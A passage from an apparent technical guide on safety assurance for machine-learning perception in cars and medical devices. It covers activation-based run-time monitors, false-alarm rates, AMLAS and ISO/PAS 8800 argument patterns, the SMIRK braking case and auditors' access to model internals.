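| Chest X-rays of adults | Chest X-rays of children | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions not formed from pigment cells | Pigment-cell lesions, which include melanoma | 0.49 | 0.57 |
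| Lidar frames with no missed road user | Frames with a missed road user | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The activation monitors performed better than the alternatives in every comparison in the table, and the medical ones used forms of the Mahalanobis distance. But only the lidar study tested how well the monitor detected wrong answers. The medical studies tested how well the monitors detected unusual images, some of which a network may still diagnose correctly.

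The surgery images show why confidence did badly. When a network that recognises instruments reported a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in familiar operations but 94% on images of robotic surgery in pigs, which contained unfamiliar instruments.

Even 0.79 is a modest score. If the threshold limits one kind of mistake (missed unusual images or false alarms) to 5%, the Mahalanobis monitor makes the other kind in 51% of cases and softmax confidence in 92%. A version that combines distances from many layers scored 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this score may be misleading because the method appears to respond mainly to differences between scanners and other changes in appearance. It did much worse on a different type of tumour imaged with the same scanner at the same institution. They also found that output-based methods tend to do better than activation-based ones on everyday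 photographs, so a carmaker can't assume that the medical ranking applies to its cameras.

The X-ray and skin results fit this explanation. Children's chests look different from adults' throughout the image, while a new kind of skin lesion may differ from known ones only in detail. No method that Di Salvo and colleagues tried exceeded 0.60 on the skin images. A hospital that wants to keep children's X-rays away from an adult classifier could check the patient's age instead.

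In the driving study, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead in 918 of 6,019 test frames. The monitor summarises activations from two early stages of the detector over four frames taken half a second apart. When Yatbaz and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised alarms on 76% of the frames without one. When they set it to catch 50%, it raised false alarms on 24% of the frames without a miss. They present the monitor as a supervisory signal to combine with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

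The confidence baseline in that study did worse than chance, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher maximum confidence. Reversing the confidence score would have given an AUROC of 0.56, and counting the detected objects might have done better. A developer should compare an activation monitor with simple alternatives like these before claiming that the internals add anything.

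### FAME and rules about the output

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, monitor the output without using activations. In their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), engineers write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time, and software turns each rule into a monitor. One of their examples is:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

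G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second.

They tested a related rule in a driving simulator. If the detector classified an object within a 30-metre cone as a pedestrian, it had to keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms, so the true rate is at most 3.6% of scenarios, with 95% confidence. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or half-hidden people, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%).

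That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test defined failure by the same rule the monitor was checking. In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule to prevent this, but it requires knowing whether the object is a pedestrian, and that information is available in the simulator but not on the road.

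They also claim that FAME offers a path to certification under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. They argue that a simple monitor verified to ASIL B could help a hard-to-verify network meet an ASIL D safety goal. The paper does not report that any assessor has agreed. The argument also requires the monitor and the network to fail independently, which is doubtful because the monitor's only information about the road comes from the network's output.

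Monitors can also track the car's surroundings instead of the network's activations. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) estimates confidence in a valet-parking system's object detector from conditions such as rain, fog and light. The method uses simulations to refine the limits on permitted conditions, and someone has to review the result. In the paper's example, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside those limits, while another allows the same speed in dry weather.

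### The false-alarm calculation

A monitor that catches 95% of unusual frames and raises false alarms on 5% of normal ones would be far better than the one in the lidar study. It would still be useless as a direct trigger for the brakes. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unusual, the hour contains about 11 unusual frames:

- true alarms: 10.8 × 0.95 ≈ 10
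- false alarms: 107,989 × 0.05 ≈ 5,400

About one alarm in 530 is genuine. To make half of the alarms genuine, the developer would have to reduce false alarms to about one in every 10,500 normal frames.

The same monitor could be useful in a hospital. Suppose a department takes 200 chest X-rays a day and one in 50 is unusual. The monitor would flag about four unusual images and ten normal ones, and a radiologist could look at all 14.

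### Filtering over time

A car can wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. If false alarms in different frames are independent, the probability of five in succession is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. That reduces false triggers to about one every 30 hours. The delay is a sixth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. The filter misses events shorter than five frames, and the probability that the monitor flags all of any given five consecutive unusual frames is 0.95⁵ = 77%.

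Like missed signs, though, false alarms tend to persist from one frame to the next, for example on a wet road. Suppose a false alarm continues into the next frame with probability 0.9. The 5,400 false alarms then form about 540 runs averaging ten frames each. About 66% of these runs (0.9⁴) last at least five frames, which leaves about 350 false triggers an hour. In the extreme case, all 5,400 come from one three-minute stretch of unusual road, and no short filter would remove them.

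Missed alarms can persist too. If the monitor treats an overturned lorry as normal in one frame, it will probably keep doing so until the car reaches the lorry. The lidar study suggests that extra frames can help only a little in practice. Using four frames instead of one reduced false alarms from 82% to 76% at the same detection rate of 95%.

### Fallbacks for cars and medical devices

The number of false alarms a product can tolerate depends on what it does after an alarm. A car can slow down and leave a larger gap, rely more on its other sensors, switch to a simpler backup system, ask the driver to take over, or stop. Slowing slightly does little harm, so the car can do it often, but braking hard on a clear motorway can cause a crash and therefore needs much stronger evidence.

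If the driver needs ten seconds to take over at 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in that time using the perception system that the monitor has just flagged as possibly unreliable. The designers therefore need another sensor or a backup that can keep the car safe until the driver is ready.

A diagnostic device can usually return "ungradable" and leave the clinician to retest or refer the patient, as IDx-DR does. This is safe only if somebody follows up, and frequent rejections are a burden. The manufacturer should report rejections by patient group, because a monitor that rejects most images from portable scanners would keep the sickest patients from benefiting from the device.

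Even when alarms are too unreliable to control a product, engineers can use them to choose which images to examine. Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequent unseen patterns may mean the network needs updating. Logged alarms could so contribute to the field data that ISO/PAS 8800 covers in its clause on operation.

### What the assurance case must show about the monitor

The safety case has to state whether the monitor detects unusual inputs, wrong answers or both, since good results on one do not show that it can detect the other. The case also needs the detection rate, the false alarms per hour or per patient, the time from error to fallback, and evidence that the fallback is safe. The developer should obtain all of this from tests of the finished product, including any filter.

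A monitor is harder to test when the network rarely makes errors. By the formula for test frames, a monitor has to catch 59 out of 59 independent errors to show a detection rate above 95%. If the network is wrong on one frame in 10,000, collecting 59 real errors takes about 590,000 independent frames. The developer can create errors faster with artificial fog or noise, but then has to show that the monitor responds to real errors in the same way.

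Failures that the monitor shares with the network are the greatest threat to the argument. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of the misses. Without shared failures, five pedestrians in 100,000 are missed by both. Now suppose half of the misses involve people in dark clothing whom the network classifies as background. Its activations resemble those for an empty road, so the monitor catches none of these cases. If it still catches 95% of the others, about 53 pedestrians in 100,000 are missed by both, more than ten times as many.

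Gutbrod and colleagues found a similar problem with the surgery images, where even their best monitor had trouble separating images with moderate smoke from clear ones. They suggest that the network, which had learned to recognise instruments, barely responded to smoke elsewhere in the image.

A monitor that analyses the input independently shares fewer failures with the perception network. One option is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which tends to reproduce unfamiliar images badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that many run-time monitors use autoencoders, and the SMIRK pedestrian braking system has one too. Another option is a large general-purpose image network, which *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends for detecting changes in driving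 scenes. Neither helps if glare blinds the camera that the monitor shares with the perception network and the monitor has learned to treat glare as normal. The developer should test such common causes of failure and count how often the network and the monitor fail together.

Like other findings from inside the model, an activation monitor's stored averages, ranges and patterns apply to only one version of the network, so the team has to rebuild and retest the monitor after every retraining.

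## Build the assurance argument and judge the internal evidence in it

A monitor's detection rate, a test score or a saliency map becomes part of an assurance case only when someone states which claim it supports and why. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives engineers a structure for linking evidence to claims in this way. Paterson and colleagues explain AMLAS using the same stop-sign detector as the BSI guide.

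### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside development, and each of its six stages produces one part of the argument. For each part, AMLAS supplies a pattern, a template in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the product's details. A pattern contains claims, the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones, the evidence for the lowest-level claims, and the context and assumptions they all depend on. In the example, the top claim is that the stop-sign detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment.

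| Stage | What the team has to show | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the vehicle's safety requirements fall to the learned component | It must find stop signs early enough for the car to stop comfortably |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | Experts review them, or engineers simulate a car whose detector obeys them |
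| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Labellers receive training, and someone checks a random sample of their boxes |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are suitable | A log records each design choice and how the team traded missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that nobody used in development | Testers add scenes that human drivers find hard |
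| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements inside the product | The team repeats its tests on the car's own computer |

Training and verification data have different purposes. Training data should be balanced, but Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect verification data with an adversarial mindset, so that data will over-represent hard but realistic cases.

Test results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements. Paterson and colleagues attach the data and learning arguments beside this claim, at assurance claim points, and keep them off the main line of reasoning. The records from stages 3 and 4 give reasons for confidence in the data and the model.

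Only one of the patterns, the one for stage 5, has a specific place for evidence from a network's internals. There, a developer can cite formal verification but must also argue that the formal model represents the network and its environment well enough. No pattern has a specific place for probes or saliency maps, though a developer can attach them to the learning argument or at another claim point.

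The argument also has to change when a new hazard emerges. One team applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer and found during deployment that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue. This would count as a success in a score based on correct diagnoses. The team had to go back to its original hazard analysis.

AMLAS sets out what a team should argue, but not how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues list some open questions, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

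### Assurance claim points in Annex B

ISO/PAS 8800 has an example argument of its own. In the August 2024 draft, ISO devotes about 19 pages of Annex B to an argument pattern for supervised machine learning and about six to claim points. The draft has one worked example for an assumption (ACP-A2), one for an inference (ACP-S1) and one for an item of evidence (ACP-E5). The public contents list gives only these labels, but the small pedestrian case from the first section can illustrate each type:

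- The case assumes that the production camera delivers images like those of the test camera. At this claim point, the developer could compare the two cameras on the same scenes.
- It infers from the test frames how the detector will perform on real streets. The developer could explain how the team chose the streets, and add an internal finding that the detector ignores backgrounds peculiar to those frames.
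- It cites a detection rate of 97% as evidence. The developer could show who labelled the frames, and that the scoring software counts misses correctly.

The annex is informative, so a company may organise its argument differently.

Not every step needs a claim point. Salay and colleagues follow computer scientist John Rushby's suggestion that the upper steps of a safety case should be deductive. For example, if a car can miss a stop sign only because the detector or the camera fails, adding the upper limits on how often each fails gives a valid upper limit on how often the car misses a sign. The uncertain steps are then at the bottom, where engineers generalise from a finite test to everything the car will meet, so claim points are most useful there.

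A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the support for it. For example, a new windscreen that tints the image is a defeater for the assumption about the cameras. Salay and colleagues describe a template by Bloomfield and others in which developers look for defeaters themselves. This search is particularly important for findings from inside the model, because an assessor may not know how the methods that produced them fail.

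### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report what they believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a maximum speed of 70 km/h. The team published the software, the trained model, the data and the safety case.

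SMIRK starts when its radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds. A detector with about 7.5 million parameters then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it reports one, a "safety cage" checks the result using an autoencoder, which rejects images unlike the training data, and a set of rules, which rejects impossible results such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes if the detection passes both checks.

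The safety case consists of 34 items. Twelve are the patterns and finished arguments for the six stages, and the table lists the other 22.

| Stage | Items | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety requirements for the system and the learned component; descriptions of the system, the component and the environment | The scope is right |
| 2 | Requirements on the model; results of a formal review | The requirements capture the safety needs |
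| 3 | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how the team generated them; results of data checks | The data are good enough |
| 4 | Training log; trained model; internal test results | The model and the way the team trained it are suitable |
| 5 | Verification log; results on separate verification data | The model meets its requirements on new images |
| 6 | Log of erroneous behaviour; driving scenarios; results from the integrated system | The complete system brakes when it should and only then |

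None of these items is an analysis of the detector's weights, activations or gradients. The list includes the trained model, which anyone can examine, but the weights alone are not a finding. Borg and colleagues write that SMIRK's models do not actively explain their outputs. They also chose testing over formal verification because testing is much more mature for this type of network. The autoencoder supports the requirement that SMIRK reject objects unlike the training data, but it analyses the camera image rather than the detector's activations, so it is not internal evidence about the detector. The claims about the detector therefore rest on behavioural and process evidence.

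Would an internal analysis have improved the case? The training and validation images contain only three of the simulator's eight human figures. Fewer than 2% of the images show no pedestrian, and 0.23% show another object, always a cylinder. A detector could therefore do well in training by reporting almost anything upright against a green field. Borg and colleagues conclude that simulated data particularly limit the validity of negative examples.

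SMIRK's test plan addresses this with 13 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid crosses the road and SMIRK must not brake. Even if the scenarios were an independent random sample, passing all 13 would only rule out a false braking rate above about 21%. Probing the detector for heads and legs might show whether it had learned more than "upright object". Placing signposts, statues and animals in front of the simulated camera would test this more directly, but someone would first have to add them to the simulator.

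An assessor can find another weakness by reading the design description, without testing the system or analysing the network. Once the safety cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in every later frame. If the autoencoder wrongly rejects a real pedestrian before SMIRK has braked, the system will ignore her for the rest of the approach.

### Do the truck's features suit the car?

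The stop-sign argument has more obvious places for internal evidence. One is the developers' decision to start from a truck's network, which they record in the development log. In AMLAS, the log supports the stage 4 claim that the model's parameters are suitable. The developers could add a narrower claim at a claim point there: "The finished detector recognises stop signs by their outline and lettering, from the car's camera height as well as from the truck's."

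To test this claim, the team could photograph 500 signs from both heights. It would find the directions in the activations that represent the outline and the lettering, remove them, and measure how many signs the detector still finds. Suppose detection falls from 96% to 40% in the truck's view but only to 85% in the car's. The claim then fails, because the detector must be relying mainly on something else in the car's view. Similar large drops in both views would support the claim, as long as removing random directions of the same size has little effect.

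The method needs its own test. The team could train several comparison networks on truck images in which every sign stands against the sky, and others on images with mixed backgrounds. An analyst who doesn't know which networks are which should be able to use the method to pick out the ones that depend on the sky.

The claim would be defeated if the team had analysed the original truck network instead of the finished detector. If the detection rate is poor on ordinary tests at car height, the detector fails regardless of the internal finding. If those tests go well, the internal finding adds only a little confidence about conditions the tests did not include.

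### Does the detector rely on a shortcut?

Stop signs usually stand at junctions, often beside a white line on the road. A detector that had learned to use the line would score well on both the development and verification data. A shortcut analysis therefore belongs under the claim, in the AMLAS pattern for stage 5, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the safety requirement. The developer might claim that the detector does not depend on road markings, poles or other objects that accompany stop signs in the data.

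An analyst could use a sparse autoencoder to list the detector's features, look for any that respond to the surroundings, and remove them to see whether the detector misses more signs. If erasing the white line from photographs makes the detector miss signs, the claim is false, whatever the feature list contains. If the list changes each time the analyst trains the autoencoder, that undermines the support for the claim but does not show that the claim is false.

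Suppose experience with similar models suggests a 20% probability that the detector relies on a shortcut. Suppose also that the analysis catches 60% of shortcuts and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. Of 100 such models, 20 have a shortcut and 80 do not. The analysis raises an alarm on 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80:

P(shortcut | alarm) = 12 / (12 + 8) = 60%

P(shortcut | clean result) = 8 / (8 + 72) = 10%

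As with the review of saliency maps, an alarm is enough reason to investigate, but the absence of one can't support the claim on its own.

These conclusions depend on the error rates of the analysis, as the table shows. All rows start from the same 20%.

| Shortcuts caught | False alarms | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 43% |
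| 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |

A development team that has never measured these rates can't know which row applies. As with saliency maps, the team can measure them by planting shortcuts, such as a small blue tag on the pole in every training image of a stop sign. It must then remove the tag from test images to confirm that the network learned to use it. Analysts should receive the altered networks unlabeled and mixed with clean ones, because people who know a shortcut is present will search harder.

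Small experiments give imprecise estimates of these rates. If the analysts catch 12 of 20 planted shortcuts and raise 2 false alarms on 20 clean networks, Wilson's formula gives a catch rate between 39% and 78% and a false alarm rate between 3% and 30%. If we vary one rate at a time within these ranges, the probability of a shortcut is between 6% and 15% after a clean result, and between 33% and 84% after an alarm.

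The starting probability needs a justification too. If it were 50% instead of 20%, a clean result would still leave a 31% chance of a shortcut. Repeating the analysis may not help much. Two clean results would lower the original 20% to about 5% if the errors were independent, but an analysis that misses the white line once will probably miss it again.

### Will the monitor give enough warning?

AMLAS stage 6 includes a claim that the developer will acceptably manage any violation of the deployment assumptions during operation. The developer could support it with a claim about an activation monitor: "In conditions outside those tested, the monitor raises an alarm in time for the car to slow down before the stop sign on at least 90% of approaches."

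"In time" needs a number. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking comfortably at 2 m/s² takes 13.9² / (2 × 2) = 48 metres to stop. If the monitor can first react when the sign is 80 metres away, the car travels 32 metres, which takes 2.3 seconds, before it has to start braking. The monitor, its filter against false alarms and the software that starts the braking must all finish within that time.

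The team can test this by driving past signs in unfamiliar conditions and counting the alarms that come in time, then measuring false alarms per hour on ordinary roads. This is the easiest of the three findings for an assessor to accept because the tests are conventional.

One possible defeater is a difference between the development and production software. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the production car's computer runs a lighter version of the machine-learning software that stores the weights less precisely. The detector may still find signs well enough, but its activations will differ slightly from those used to set the monitor's thresholds, so a team that calibrated the monitor on the development version has to check it again on the production one. Another defeater would be evidence that the monitor and the detector fail on the same approaches.

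An activation monitor also can't detect when the safety requirement itself is out of date. If a road authority raises the speed limit, a car may need to find signs from farther away than 80 metres, even though the images look normal. Paterson and colleagues therefore also recommend offline monitoring, in which people review changes in the operating environment.

### Explainability as safety evidence

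Researchers disagree about whether findings like these belong in a safety case at all. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that they do. Their case study is a model that helps doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. Two of the four researchers, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, also co-wrote AMLAS.

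Jia and colleagues consider good performance necessary but not sufficient for safety. One of the two uses they give for explanations in validating a model is to show that it bases its predictions on clinically meaningful factors. An explanation method ranks the inputs by importance, and clinicians judge the ranking. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to extracted rules because clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on exact rules. For images, where a highlighted region may not match any medical concept, they suggest concept-based methods such as TCAV.

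The other task is to measure robustness using counterfactual examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change the model's answer. Suppose the smallest such change for a patient is 0.3 units in one measurement and 0.4 in another, after scaling both to a common range. The distance between the original and altered inputs is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A larger distance means the model is more robust.

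Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A ranking that clinicians agree with may still misrepresent what the model computes. A model that ignored a patient's oxygen level would seem very robust to changes in it, even though a large fall should change the advice. Jia and colleagues accept that explanations cannot assure safety by themselves, so the disagreement is about how much explanations add.

Some of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so an assessor could repeat them without the weights, and they count here as behavioural evidence. The argument for explanations in healthcare is therefore partly an argument for better-designed behavioural tests.

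### Is good performance enough?

The opposing view is that a product which performs well in realistic trials needs no explanation. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, stresses that developers can achieve goals such as reliability without explainability, and that the benefits of explainability still need to be proven in practice. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) questions the common assumption that clinicians have the technical expertise to interrogate and debug a model. Ghassemi and colleagues' preference for thorough validation over explanations of individual results also supports this view.

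The objection about expertise applies less to assessors, who can hire specialists and spend weeks on an analysis that a doctor would have to understand in a minute. The survey also acknowledges that explanations might be needed where mistakes can kill people. But the best reply to the performance view is that a trial only shows how a system performs in the conditions tested. A detector that relies on the white line can pass every test at marked junctions and still fail at an unmarked one.

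The strength of this reply depends on the product. A clinical trial can resemble everyday use quite closely, as the IDx-DR trial did, and a clinician can retest or refer a patient when the device returns no result. A car meets rare hazards at speed, often with nobody ready to take over, so its tests leave more uncertainty about its safety. But supporters of performance testing can point out that none of the internal analyses described so far caught a dangerous fault that competent testing had missed. Until one does, internal evidence is easier to justify as an addition to a test programme than as a reason to shorten it.

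### How much access does an assessor need?

An auditor with black-box access can only run the system and see its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a rigorous audit needs more access than this. Their paper is about AI audits in general, not just those of cars or medical devices.

An auditor with the detector's weights can test far more images in the same time than one without them. A colour image from a camera like SMIRK's has 752 × 480 × 3 = 1,082,880 values. An auditor without the weights could find which values most affect the detector's score by changing each one slightly and rerunning the detector, which would take more than a million runs. With the weights, one forward and one backward pass give all the gradients, which the auditor can use to search for small changes that make the detector miss a pedestrian.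 More efficient black-box searches exist, but an auditor with the weights can use those too.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an informative audit, and that it carries less risk than stronger forms of access. Black-box results show how the system would behave in practice, and the same method works for any type of model. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. Its position is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, because it treats that access only as a minimum.

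For a car or medical device, the level of access to the model should depend on the claim being made. Black-box access is enough to support "the detector finds 95% of stop signs", but not "the detector does not use the feature for white lines".

Developers have good reasons to keep the weights confidential. A competitor could copy the product, and an attacker could use the gradients to design stickers that hide stop signs from the model. The EU's AI Act accounts for these risks by allowing notified bodies to examine a medical device's model only as a last resort.

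An assessor can still check internal evidence when the developer needs to keep the model confidential. The assessor can write the analysis and watch the developer run it on the developer's own computers, so that only the results leave the developer's site. The assessor can also send the developer a set of comparison networks, some with planted shortcuts, and score how well the developer's method finds them. This tests the method without exposing the product, but it doesn't show that the developer applied the method properly to the product. If a developer refuses every form of supervised access, the assessor should give no credit for the internal finding and judge the product on its other evidence.

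### An assessor's checklist

An internal finding that fails any of these checks may still help the developers improve the model, but the assessor should not count it toward a safety claim.

1. Did the developer write down the claim, and the result that would refute it, before running the analysis? "The detector uses sensible features" is too vague to fail. "Removing the white-line feature changes fewer than 1% of detections" can fail.
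2. Has someone measured the method's error rates on this type of model? A catch rate measured on a classifier for whole photographs says little about an object detector.
3. Were the people and data independent? In the SMIRK project, engineers from one company led the verification and had no part in developing the model, which another company had led. An internal analysis needs the same separation. It should also use images from outside the training set, or it may share the gaps in the training data.
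4. Does the finding apply to the exact version on sale? The developer should record a digital fingerprint of the weights file and show that it matches the product.
5. Will the developer repeat the analysis after every retraining? Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update the model. The safety case should name the person responsible and state what happens if the new result is worse.
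6. Has the developer reported every analysis, including those that failed or raised an alarm? Suppose a model has a shortcut and each of five independent methods has a 40% chance of missing it. The probability that at least one gives a clean result is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%, so a developer who reports only the best result can nearly always produce a clean one.
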